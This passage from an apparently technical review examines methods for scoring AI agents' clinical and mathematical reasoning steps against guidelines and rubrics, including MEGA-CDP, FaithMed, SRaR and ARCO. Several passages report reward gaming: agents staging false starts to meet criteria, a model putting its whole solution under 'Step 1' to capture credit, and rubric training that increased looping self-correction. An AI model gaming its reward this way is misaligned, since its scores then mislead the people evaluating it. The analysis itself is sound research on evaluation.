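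The figures for single diseases may overstate how well the method works. Among the diverticulitis patients, the judge scores every correct trajectory against a diverticulitis document and every incorrect one against a different document, because the document depends on the final diagnosis. If the judge gives higher scores when it reads the diverticulitis text, perhaps because that text is longer or less demanding, the AUROC rises without any better insight into the steps. The results for all three diseases together are less exposed to this problem, because a wrong "diverticulitis" in a patient with pancreatitis is scored against the same document as a right one. With three guidelines, those AUROCs were 0.91 for the smaller agent and 0.94 for the larger. But every patient had one of the three target diseases, so the test cannot show how GLEAN would rate a confident diagnosis of diverticulitis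 in someone with bowel cancer.

GLEAN uses differential checks to catch diagnoses that are consistent but wrong. To find competing diagnoses, Zhang and colleagues looked at the answers the agents had generated for other patients with the same disease and picked two at random from the similar ones. A hospital could not group patients this way because it would not yet know the disease. The grouping may also bias the comparison. If the agent's answer is wrong, the true diagnosis is likely to be among the candidates, since about half of the runs reached it, whereas every candidate is wrong if the agent is right. A competing guideline is therefore more likely to fit well when the agent is wrong, which is when the score should fall.

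A deployed system would have to produce the alternatives itself, for example by asking a model what else could explain the symptoms, and some of its suggestions would be poor. Guideline expansion doesn't need these alternatives, so its gains are safer to rely on. On its own, it raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.932 for the smaller agent and from 0.939 to 0.947 for the larger. The Brier score also improved, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.056 for the smaller agent and from 0.055 to 0.063 for the larger. One likely cause is that the calibrator is set up for the lowest of three ratings, and adding a fourth can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged.

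## Compiling the guideline into explicit pathways first

GLEAN's judge reinterprets the guideline at every step, and a reviewer sees only the resulting score. The alternative is to interpret the guideline once, record the result as rules or reference pathways, and compare every agent with those. A reference pathway is the ordered list of decisions that a guideline prescribes for one kind of case. Clinicians can read and correct the rules before anyone relies on them, and a reviewer can trace a low score to a particular rule and the guideline sentence behind it. A list of required steps also makes omissions visible. In the pancreatitis example, if the pathway included the enzyme test, no step by the agent would match that entry.

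The American clause on antibiotics for diverticulitis might look like this in Python, with the advice to scan first added at the top:

```python
def antibiotics(scan_done, uncomplicated, high_risk,
                frail_or_immunocompromised, safe_at_home):
    if not scan_done:
        return "scan first"
    if not uncomplicated:
        return "outside this clause"
    if high_risk or frail_or_immunocompromised or not safe_at_home:
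        return "exempt from this clause"
    return "suggest no antibiotics"
```

At step 2 of the diverticulitis case, the function returns "scan first". The agent prescribed antibiotics instead, so the step scores badly, as it would for any other patient in the same position. The approach depends on translating the guideline accurately, because a function that lacks an exemption is wrong about every patient the exemption covers, whereas a judge that misreads a clause once may read it correctly the next time.

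### Four decades of encoding by hand

Researchers began turning guidelines into programs in the early 1980s and developed many special-purpose languages from the late 1990s on, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues*. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, distinguish two families of these languages. Arden Syntax, one of the best-known, splits medical knowledge into modules that each handle a single decision. Each module contains the context in which its rule is relevant, the conditions that trigger it and the resulting action. GLIF, Asbru and PROforma represent whole plans, in which decisions and actions follow one another or run in parallel over time.

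Some of this work checked doctors' decisions against guidelines, much as step scoring checks an agent's steps. Anani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*, used the Guideline Definition Language (GDL) of openEHR, an open standard for health records. GDL ties each rule to standard definitions of data such as a blood glucose reading, so that hospitals using the standard can share rules. The team encoded 14 of 19 reasons not to give a stroke patient thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots. One reason, a score above 25 on a stroke severity scale, was easy to encode. The five they could not encode contained vague words such as "unclear" and "major", or left out a time limit, as in "recent severe haemorrhage". A stroke physician explained what these meant, but the team decided that an objective version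 would need agreement among several experts.

In *Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry*, Anani, Mazya and colleagues (2017) tested the finished rules on 49 invented patients, and the results matched a manual check. They then ran the rules on the records of 18,400 real patients from 232 hospitals, and the results matched a conventional statistical analysis for every patient. This shows that the rules ran correctly on a large registry, but it does not test whether the guideline was interpreted correctly, because both analyses used the same criteria.

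One result also shows how fixed rules go out of date. The share of patients treated more than three hours after their stroke began rose from 8.2% in 2006–2007 to 27.9% in 2010–2011. A guideline update had extended the limit from three hours to four and a half, and only 1.8% of the later patients exceeded the new limit. Scoring them by the old rule would have shown a sharp drop in compliance.

Despite such results, these languages have had "very little practical use", according to *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*. The main reason it gives is the gap between the concepts in a guideline and the data in a hospital's records. In Arden Syntax, each module contained data definitions that worked only locally, which became known as the curly braces problem. GDL's standard definitions solve this in principle, but Anani and colleagues still had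 to map the stroke registry onto them by hand.

Compiling guidelines is also slow, and there are many to compile. In November 2015, an American clearinghouse listed 486 guidelines for hypertension alone. In the abstracts of the *2023 MCBK global meeting*, Scott, McCay and Rowark describe a NICE project to make its guidance computable. The project took up part of 2022 and 2023, with two in-person events and fortnightly calls in between, and focused on one section of one diabetes guideline. Sutton and colleagues found PROforma adequate for the clinical logic of a blood pressure guideline, but so awkward to read and write that they drew ordinary software diagrams first and translated those into PROforma. Their discussions also revealed ambiguities in the guideline that only clinicians could settle.

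### Translation by language models

Language models make the translation practical to attempt for thousands of guidelines. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converts text to code in stages. A model first splits each document into passages and extracts candidate recommendations, noting the population, condition, action and exceptions. It discards any that lack a concrete action or cannot be written as a condition followed by an action. It then turns each remaining recommendation into a decision tree, whose internal nodes are simple tests such as "age 65 or over" and whose leaves are the prescribed outputs. A conventional program, rather than a language model, converts the tree into a Python function.

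The hard step is turning recommendations into valid trees. From 841 documents, Shen and colleagues extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations and kept 3,796. Only 2,800 of these became valid trees, a loss of 26%, but 2,793 of the trees became working functions. Writing the code rarely fails once the logic is clear. A model checks that each tree is complete and uses only variables found in the guideline, and test runs check that the function works and agrees with the tree. Both checks are automatic, and a function can pass the test runs even if its tree misrepresents the guideline.

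Shen and colleagues used the functions to generate training questions, including pairs of cases in which changing one fact about the patient changes the correct action. They then tested the trained 9-billion-parameter model on guidelines it had not seen. It chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, up from 58.7% before training. When it also had to state guideline conditions that supported the action, it scored 58.9% with one judge model and 60.1% with another. It therefore chose the right action without adequate grounds in roughly one case in twelve.

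*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a translation that clinicians checked rule by rule. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 list the medical terms in a guideline, then the relations between them, such as "the patient has" and "offer", and finally the rules. The rules are in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out everything that follows from a set of rules and facts. One rule is to offer a pancreatic CT scan to a patient who has pancreatic abnormalities but not jaundice.

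Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text. For the lung cancer guideline, they judged an average of 54.8% of the translations completely correct. Asking the model for the rules in a single step gave 58.2%, which was not significantly different. Working in stages therefore did not make the rules more accurate here, but it left fewer recommendations untranslated. Results were better for the pancreatic cancer guideline, but all the worked examples in the prompts came from it, so lung cancer is the fairer test of how well the method transfers.

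The model's errors were typically omissions. It would drop the word "urgent", or record that a patient needs surveillance without recording what for. It rarely invented content. It also failed on "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct", because it never represented the drainage as a separate action. Some guideline sentences don't belong in a patient-level rule, such as one saying that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan.

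Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. Of the recommendations the program made, 89% were correct, and it made 77% of those it should have made. Most of these errors came from the facts the model extracted about the patient, not from the rules. This matters for step scoring because any compiled rule needs structured facts as input. The solver also treats any fact not on record as false. If nobody has checked for jaundice, the program concludes that the patient doesn't have it, but a step scorer would need to distinguish an agent that ruled out jaundice from one that never checked for it.

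Long guidelines are also hard to compile because a decision on one page may lead to a treatment many pages later. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) divides the document into sections, each with marked entry and exit points. A model builds a graph for each section by identifying what can follow each decision, and the system then merges the graphs wherever two nodes mean the same thing. Human reviewers produced a reference graph for one prostate cancer guideline. The system found 49 of the reference graph's 56 connections (87.5%), compared with 9 for the better of two general-purpose methods using the same model.

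However, the reference supported only 49 of the 71 connections (69%) in the system's graph. A pathway is correct only if every connection in it is correct, so if errors were independent, a pathway with four connections would be correct only 23% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure may well be higher, but a score for whole pathways is still more sensitive to translation errors than a score for single recommendations.

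One way around these errors is to start from flowcharts that experts have already drawn. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took 55 decision trees for 17 cancers from the American guidelines that Unell and colleagues also used. GPT-4o listed every route from the start of a tree to an endpoint, and people reviewed the routes by hand. Language models then described a patient for each route and wrote a multiple-choice question about the next step. This approach limited coverage. *MedGUIDE* left out trees with ambiguous endpoints or loops, although real care often loops, as when a doctor treats, retests and treats again. Its quality filters also cut the 16,000 questions to 7,747.

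Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose a tree from the patient's description, and it chose correctly 98% of the time. Using the description avoids a problem in GLEAN, where a wrong diagnosis brings in the guideline for that wrong diagnosis. However, choosing the right tree is much easier when the description names the cancer than when a patient arrives with abdominal pain.

### MEGA-CDP: 42,353 pathways

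*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) presents MEGA-CDP, the largest collection of compiled pathways, built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. (The cardiology audit described earlier is a separate work by authors with the same surnames.) GPT-5.2 turns each guideline into a tree of yes/no questions about the patient, one criterion per question, and quotes the sentences that support each node. Each route through a tree is a reference pathway, and the 42,353 pathways average 6.5 questions each. GPT-5.2 then writes a synthetic case to fit each pathway.

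A model and human reviewers checked samples from 500 guidelines. They found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the cases, while Gupta and colleagues' clinicians found fault with almost half of the lung cancer translations. The two checks were probably looking for different things. The MEGA-CDP check looked for contradictions, unsupported logic and mismatches between the tree, the pathway and the case. GPT-5.2 writes each case from its pathway, so the case will usually match the pathway even if the pathway omits an exemption in the guideline. Such omissions were the most common fault that Gupta and colleagues found. The 0.5% rate is therefore better read as the share of pathways with obvious faults than as the share that misrepresent the guideline.

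Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 cases in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model gets the guideline and the full case and writes out its steps and conclusion. In the multi-turn setting, the model gets the guideline and the purpose of the consultation, and must question a simulated patient who answers only "Yes" or "No". The questions it asks count as its pathway.

### From matching steps to a pathway cost

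A judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every step of the reference with every step the tested model took. It rates each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the two steps cover the same decision point with the same logic. Chen and colleagues average five ratings and rescale the result to a consistency $C_{i,j}$ between 0 and 1. The judge's task is easier than in GLEAN because it compares two short statements instead of applying a whole document to a patient.

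These ratings are already useful for checking single steps. Chen and colleagues used human annotations to set the threshold for a match at 0.7, so the model probably missed any reference step with no rating that high.

To score the whole pathway, they use dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may differ in length. The alignment pairs the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other. In between it can never go backwards, but it may pair one step with several neighbours. Each pair has a distance $D_{i,j}=1-C_{i,j}$. The method finds the alignment with the lowest total distance and divides that total by the number of pairs, $K$:

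$$\text{PCC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{i_k,j_k}$$

This is the pathway consistency cost, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match at all.

Suppose the reference order for a patient with abdominal pain is examination, blood tests, CT scan. (MEGA-CDP's steps are questions about findings, but the arithmetic is the same.) The judge gives the matching steps consistencies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. It gives blood tests paired with CT 0.2, and every other pair 0.1. An agent that follows the reference order has distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so its cost is 0.4 / 3 = 0.13.

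Another agent does the same three things but scans before the blood tests. Its distances are as follows.

| Reference step | Agent: examination | Agent: CT scan | Agent: blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blood tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CT scan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The good matches for blood tests and CT (0.1 and 0.2) cross, so no alignment can use both. The diagonal has the lowest total, 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the cost is 1.7 / 3 = 0.57. A four-pair alignment has a lower average (0.45) but a higher total (1.8), and the method uses the alignment with the lowest total.

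The same calculation penalizes late blood tests more than missing ones. An agent that examines the patient, skips the blood tests and goes straight to the scan has a cost of 0.37, compared with 0.57 for doing the tests late. Running the blood tests twice in a row also gives a slightly lower cost than running them once (0.125 compared with 0.133), because the extra good match lowers the average. One of the alternative measures that Chen and colleagues tried avoids the first problem. It counts the largest set of matched steps that are in the right order, so late tests and missing tests both score two out of three.

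### What the 16 models did

The table shows eight of the models, all since superseded or from older families, and the average for all 16.

| Model | Single-turn cost | Single-turn accuracy | Multi-turn cost | Multi-turn accuracy | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
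| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 37.3% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 22.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 51.3% | 66.2% | 69.2% | 26.3% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 35.1% | 98.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 46.6% | 57.6% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 24.1% |
| Average of all 16 | 40.4% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 24.9% | 84.0% |

Following the pathway is only loosely related to reaching the right conclusion. Across the 16 models, the correlation between cost and accuracy is only about −0.2. GPT-5.4 had the lowest single-turn cost but ranked 11th in accuracy, while Qwen3-235B was the most accurate but ranked ninth on cost. Chen and colleagues also show a dialogue in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision despite reversing, skipping, omitting and adding steps. Averages and one example cannot show how often this happens.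 That would require reporting cost separately for right and wrong answers.

Qwen3-Next-80B's Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, was slightly more accurate than the Instruct version in both settings but had much higher costs. It may do part of the work in its preliminary reasoning and list fewer steps in the answer, in which case the cost would partly reflect how a model presents its work.

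The multi-turn setting exaggerates how badly the models did. Many failed to keep to the required format or finish the dialogue. If an unfinished dialogue counts as a complete mismatch, as HuatuoGPT's figures suggest, GPT-5.4's finished dialogues had an average mismatch of about 56%, the same as Claude's. The simulated patient can also distort the results, because it is instructed to make up a plausible answer when the case does not contain one. A model that asks something off the reference pathway may get an invented "Yes" that points to a different branch of the guideline. It can then follow the guideline correctly for the patient described to it and still get the case wrong.

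Chen and colleagues checked the cost measure against human judgement. For each of 200 pairs of model pathways from the multi-turn setting, two annotators chose the one closer to the reference pathway. The cost measure matched the annotators' choices 90% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so it evidently measures closeness to the reference well. The annotators were not asked which pathway was better for the patient, so this result does not show whether a closer pathway is a better one.

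### When the order matters

A swap carries the same penalty, 0.57, whether it is a serious error or makes little difference. Reversing the NICE recommendation to scan before draining the bile duct is a serious error, because the recommendation is about the order. Prescribing before the scan in the diverticulitis case was the same kind of error. But if an agent orders blood tests and a CT scan together, and waits for both before treating, it makes little difference which it lists first, unless the blood results could change whether or how to scan.

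In MEGA-CDP, some of the question order does not come from the guideline. The prompt for building the trees has GPT-5.2 split any rule with several criteria into successive questions. For example, NICE advises considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of several other symptoms. A tree has to put either age or weight loss first, and the recommendation gives no reason to prefer one. A model that asks in the other order gathers the same facts and reaches the same conclusion, but it scores lower. Gupta and colleagues' translation keeps these conditions in a single rule, where their order has no effect.

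A single reference list also cannot represent cases with several acceptable routes. The older languages handled ordering better. In PROforma, an arrow between two tasks means the second cannot start until the first has finished, and tasks with no such constraint between them can go in any order. A scorer using such a plan could penalise a swap only where the guideline requires one step to wait for the other.

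## Writing criteria and attaching them to steps

A rubric penalises a change in the order of steps only if one of its criteria is about order. Experts reduce a guideline, or the principles behind it, to yes/no criteria such as "confirms the diagnosis with a scan before treating". An agent can meet that criterion whether it requests blood tests before or after the scan. The same criterion works for other diseases that doctors confirm with a scan, so nobody has to write a full pathway for each kind of patient. MEGA-CDP has more than 42,000 pathways, while FaithMed, which trains medical agents with a rubric, uses 15 criteria for every question.

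This creates two problems that pathways don't have. The criteria must be usable by a judge model and must separate good steps from bad ones. Someone must also decide which step each criterion applies to, because it makes no sense to mark down the history-taking in step 1 for not including a scan.

Experts can write criteria for each case, but this takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical test set. General criteria take much less work because experts write them only once.

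### From 26 criteria to 15

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train small language models to answer medical questions by searching a library. The library contains research abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia articles and the guideline collection used in GLEAN, which is by a different group. At each step, the agent writes out its reasoning and then either searches or gives its final answer.

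With clinicians, they wrote criteria for the five parts of evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing clinical decisions on the best available research:

- **Ask:** turn the patient's problem into a clear question.
- **Acquire:** search for evidence that answers it.
- **Appraise:** judge whether the evidence is relevant and what it supports.
- **Apply:** check that the evidence fits this patient.
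- **Assess:** review the decision.

These are principles for handling evidence, not recommendations about any disease, which is why so few criteria can cover every question.

The first version had 26 criteria. A judge model marked 300 runs by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, against all of them, and three rules then determined what to change. A language model merged two criteria if their results had a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7. The system removed any criterion that the runs met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A language model rewrote any criterion that was inapplicable in more than 80% of cases. After three rounds, 15 criteria were left, three for each part, and none triggered a rule. A medical expert then made the final edits.

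These rules select criteria that distinguish between runs, which are not always the criteria that matter most. For example, if DeepSeek-R1 met the criterion "checks for drug allergies before prescribing" in 96% of its runs, the procedure would delete it, even though a smaller model might often skip the check and a patient could die as a result. Only the expert's final edit guards against losing such criteria.

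Some of the surviving criteria also reward how an agent writes more than how it reasons. One criterion under Assess is meant to catch agents that settle on an answer too early. To meet it, the agent must name a tempting wrong answer, point to the finding that rules it out, and switch to a better one. An agent that gets the answer right at once can't do this. Another requires an expression of uncertainty when the evidence is weak but, as worded, also fails a confident answer that rests on strong evidence. This probably helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 14.6 out of 100 on Assess, compared with 94.7 on Ask. Training on such criteria rewards an agent for staging false starts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

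### Fixed rules for attaching criteria

FaithMed attaches criteria to each step according to its type. The Ask criteria apply to the first step, the Acquire criteria to any search, and the Assess criteria to the final answer. The Appraise and Apply criteria cover any step where the agent has just received search results. A step can fall under several of these rules at once.

| Type of step | Parts that apply | Number of criteria |
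|---|---|---|
| First step, a search | Ask, Acquire | 6 |
| Later search, with results to read | Acquire, Appraise, Apply | 9 |
| Final answer, with results to read | Appraise, Apply, Assess | 9 |
| Final answer given immediately | Ask, Assess | 6 |

The judge model receives the step, the latest search results and the relevant criteria, and marks each criterion 1 or 0. FaithMed then compares the step with similar steps in other attempts at the same question. All first steps form one group, because every agent has only the question at that point. Later steps belong to the same group if the search results just before them were nearly the same.

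Suppose four attempts start with a search about antibiotics for diverticulitis, and only two criteria distinguish them. The first two attempts state a specific question, and only the first specifies in its search that the patient is low-risk. For each criterion, FaithMed subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score. The averages are 0.5 for the question and 0.25 for the search, so the first attempt gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, the second gets 0.25, and the others get −0.75 each. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.83, gives process advantages of about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. A criterion that all four attempts met would not change these values.

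The final advantage for step $k$ of attempt $i$ combines this with the usual advantage for a correct answer:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, so the best of the four searches gains only about 0.08, while the outcome advantage is often around $1$ or $-1$. The rubric matters most when all attempts are right or all are wrong, because the agent can then learn only from the process term.

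### What judging each step added

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on seven sets of medical questions. They also trained versions that got one rubric score for the whole run, which they call an episode-level reward. In a second series, the models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's successful runs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

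| Reward during training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, imitation first | 4B, imitation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Final answer | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Final answer and episode-level rubric | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Final answer and step-level rubric | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without imitation, step-level rewards beat episode-level rewards by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. The gains over training on the final answer alone were 6.8 and 4.7 points. The abstract reports their average, 5.8, but the introduction gives 10.8, which doesn't match the results.

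An episode-level reward gives every step credit or blame for the whole run, so a good first search loses credit if the agent later misreads the results, and a careless search gains credit if the final answer is well argued. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing similar steps while giving each one the score for the whole run. That helped only a little, so most of the benefit comes from scoring each step by its own criteria.

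The size of the benefit is less certain. More than half of the larger model's gain over outcome-only training comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test set of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On another test set, MMLU-Pro-Health, its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. When the models first imitated DeepSeek-R1, step-level rewards improved on outcome-only training by only 1.1 and 2.1 points. A small model may therefore be able to learn much of what it gains from the rubric by copying a larger model.

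Rubric scores also rose, with the larger model going from 30.2 to 53.9 on Acquire and from 23.3 to 41.4 on Apply. It was trained on these criteria, so the increase shows that the training worked but is weak evidence of better reasoning in general. The parts of the rubric do seem to measure different things. When Zhang and colleagues left one part (Acquire, Appraise, Apply or Assess) out of the smaller model's training, its score on that part fell by 8 to 9.4 points, more than its score on any other part.

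### A judge chooses the step

Fixed rules are easy to write for FaithMed because its agents can only search or answer. In a mathematical proof, nobody knows in advance which step will contain the key substitution. SRaR, the method in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), therefore has a judge model read the whole solution, decide whether it meets each criterion, and name the step most relevant to that criterion.

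They first measured how often a single reward for the whole response would credit wrong steps or penalize right ones. In about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with an incorrect answer were right. They prompted a language model to judge each step on the assumption that the previous steps were correct. A step that follows properly from an earlier mistake could therefore count as right, so the 49.9% may be too high.

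SRaR uses different criteria for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, and the system sorts the solutions into correct and incorrect. GPT-5 then compares the two groups and writes seven or eight criteria. Most describe a necessary step, and the rest describe a common mistake or an especially good idea. The necessary steps share a total reward of 0.8, the good ideas share a total reward of 1, and the mistakes share a total penalty of 1. SRaR adds up the rewards at each numbered step and normalises the sum against the same step number in other attempts.

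In the diverticulitis case from the earlier GRPO example, two of the four attempts reached the right diagnosis, and one of those two prescribed antibiotics first. Suppose the rubric lists four necessary steps, scored 0.2 each, and two mistakes, scored −0.5 each. At step 2, the antibiotics-first run makes one of the mistakes and the others each complete a necessary step. After normalisation, the early prescription gets −1.73 and the other three steps get +0.58 each. The run's correct diagnosis still gives it an outcome advantage of +1, so the total for the prescription is −0.73. Training discourages the prescription but can still reinforce the rest of the run. With FaithMed's weight of 0.05, the total would be +0.91, and training would reinforce the prescription too.

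Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which combines the same criteria into one score for the whole response. On six mathematics benchmarks, SRaR's average accuracy was 72.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 69.0% for RaR, and 75.8% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.1%. SRaR also beat RaR on four programming benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. These gains are in the same direction as FaithMed's result. But Xie and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, and a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming.

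Models trained with SRaR also loop less than those trained with RaR, where looping means revising repeatedly without settling on an answer. On a set of competition problems, 26.5% of responses looped after training with SRaR, compared with 48.1% after training with RaR. The SRaR paper argues that a rubric score for the whole response encourages looping because visible checking and self-correction raise the score. SRaR limits this incentive by giving credit only to the step that earned it, and by normalising the rubric score separately from the reward for a correct answer.

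RaR cannot be the only cause of the looping, because the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses. A response counted as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs. The untrained model averaged only 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so its loops were of a different kind. That average rose to 25.4 with RaR and 14.8 with SRaR. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on final answers, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to the rubric.

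Normalising across attempts was essential. Without it, criteria that every attempt met still earned a reward, and the model learned to put its entire solution under the heading "Step 1", so that one step received all the credit. Average accuracy fell from the full method's 72.5% to 56.8%, not far above the untrained model's 53.0%. Keeping the rubric and outcome rewards separate mattered much less, as merging them still gave 72.1%.

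### The early prescription under both methods

The antibiotics in step 2 might score well on FaithMed's own rubric, because none of its 15 criteria mentions scans. If the agent had looked up the American clause on antibiotics, it could meet a criterion under Apply by writing that the clause is about low-risk patients and that this patient is low-risk. The criterion requires the agent to compare the evidence with the patient explicitly, but not to act on the comparison. To catch the error, a hospital would need to add a criterion such as "a scan has confirmed the diagnosis" and a rule that attaches it to prescriptions.

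With that rule, the criterion always applies to step 2 and never to step 3. The judge is given the examination findings but no scan, so it marks the criterion as unmet. The later scan that confirms diverticulitis can't make the prescription look better in hindsight. But the rule is crude, because it would also attach the criterion to a prescription for pain relief, which doesn't need to wait for a scan. To avoid marking that prescription down, somebody would have to write an exception or let the judge mark the criterion as not applicable.

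SRaR's judge would read all three steps and choose one. Step 2 is the natural choice for "treats before scanning", but step 3 is defensible because the scan came too late. In the earlier example, choosing step 3 would move the −0.73 to the CT scan and leave the prescription with +1. Training would then discourage the scan and encourage the early antibiotics.

Such disagreements are common even in mathematics. Two of SRaR's authors checked 664 criteria from 100 solutions and agreed with the judge on whether the solution met the criterion in 89.3% of cases. When the authors and the judge both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because the solutions were short, averaging 3.6 steps on one of the hardest benchmarks and 1.6 on another. Choosing the right step would be harder in a hospital case with 20 steps. Repeating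 the judgement would resolve few disagreements, because the judge chose the same step 99.7% of the time when given the same solution again.

The methods also differ in what they compare a step with. SRaR compares one agent's step 2 with another's, even if one is prescribing while the other is still taking a history. FaithMed compares steps that follow similar evidence, which suits clinical work better because agents reach the same point at different times. But an agent with an unusual set of findings may have no comparable steps, and then its process advantage is zero.

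Neither method handles omissions well. In the pancreatitis example, the agent never ordered an enzyme test, so a rule for test orders has no step to attach to, and a rule for final answers would penalise the diagnosis instead of the point where the test was due. SRaR's judge can report that a criterion has no relevant step or concerns the whole solution, but the formula rewards only numbered steps, so those criteria appear to have no effect. An unmet "necessary step" earns zero rather than a penalty. The agent that omitted the test scores lower relative to other attempts only if they earn credit at a step where it also has a criterion attached.

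### When models write the criteria

SRaR's rubrics aren't based on an expert document, but each problem has a known answer that separates good solutions from bad ones. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a model to write new criteria for every step. Its agents answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. After each search or answer, the model writes three criteria, rates the step from −1 to 1 on each, and averages the ratings. This removes the attribution problem, since the model writes each criterion for the step being judged.

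The model first learns from criteria and ratings by GPT-5.4. After that, its main training signal is that the step scores should add up to the final result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\Bigl(\sum_t s_t-R\Bigr)^2$$

In the diverticulitis case, the three scores should therefore add up to 1, because the diagnosis was correct. Scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7 fit, but so do 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which make the early prescription look like the best step. The formula doesn't favour either set. The model might still produce the first because of what it learned from GPT-5.4, but no guideline is involved at any point. The ratings on individual criteria are even less constrained, since only their average affects the formula.

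Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three question sets with two agent models, and it gave the most exact answers in every case. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 38.0% when they used the same three criteria at every step. They take this as evidence that adapting the criteria helps. It could equally be evidence for attribution, because the fixed version judged searches and final answers by the same criteria, and FaithMed's rules avoid this.

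Tian and colleagues also checked whether the criteria describe the specific step they were written for. They gave another model the criteria and four actions from the same run, and asked it to pick the matching action. It was right 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the question set and the agent, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The criteria therefore carry some information about their step, but about half the time they fit another step at least as well. Asking for more criteria didn't add much variety, as nine criteria still covered only about three distinct themes.

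*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a model write one rubric for each type of task, using only a task description and its existing knowledge. The rubric has five dimensions, such as choosing the right tool or recovering from errors, each with a description of every score from 1 to 5. A judge rates every step on every dimension and also estimates, from 0 to 1, how relevant the dimension is to that step. The relevance estimate makes attribution softer, because a criterion can count fully at one step and partly at another.

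The printed formula for combining the ratings is flawed because it multiplies each rating by its relevance but doesn't divide by the total relevance. As a result, an agent gets a low score on any dimension that matters at only a few steps, however well it handles them. Suppose the dimension is "confirms before treating", and the three steps of the diverticulitis case have ratings of 4, 1 and 3 and relevance of 0.1, 1 and 0.4. If the steps otherwise count equally, the formula gives 2.6 / 3 = 0.87, which is below the lowest possible rating. Dividing by the total relevance, as the appendix does, gives 2.6 / 1.5 = 1.73.

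AdaRubric's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.79 on three sets of web, tool and computing tasks, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 when GPT-4 rated the runs without a rubric. On the web tasks, Ding also had a model rate each step on fixed, generic dimensions, using as many model calls as AdaRubric. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.68, compared with AdaRubric's 0.79, so the task-specific criteria contributed more than the extra computation. AdaRubric takes a lot of computation, about 40 model calls for a typical web task.

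Five experts rated the generated rubrics at 4.3 out of 5 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, close to the 4.6 and 4.5 they gave to rubrics written by experts. The generated rubrics sometimes lacked specialist criteria, such as how to handle a website's request limits. Ding examined 50 cases where AdaRubric and people disagreed and found that 28% involved unwritten conventions of the field.

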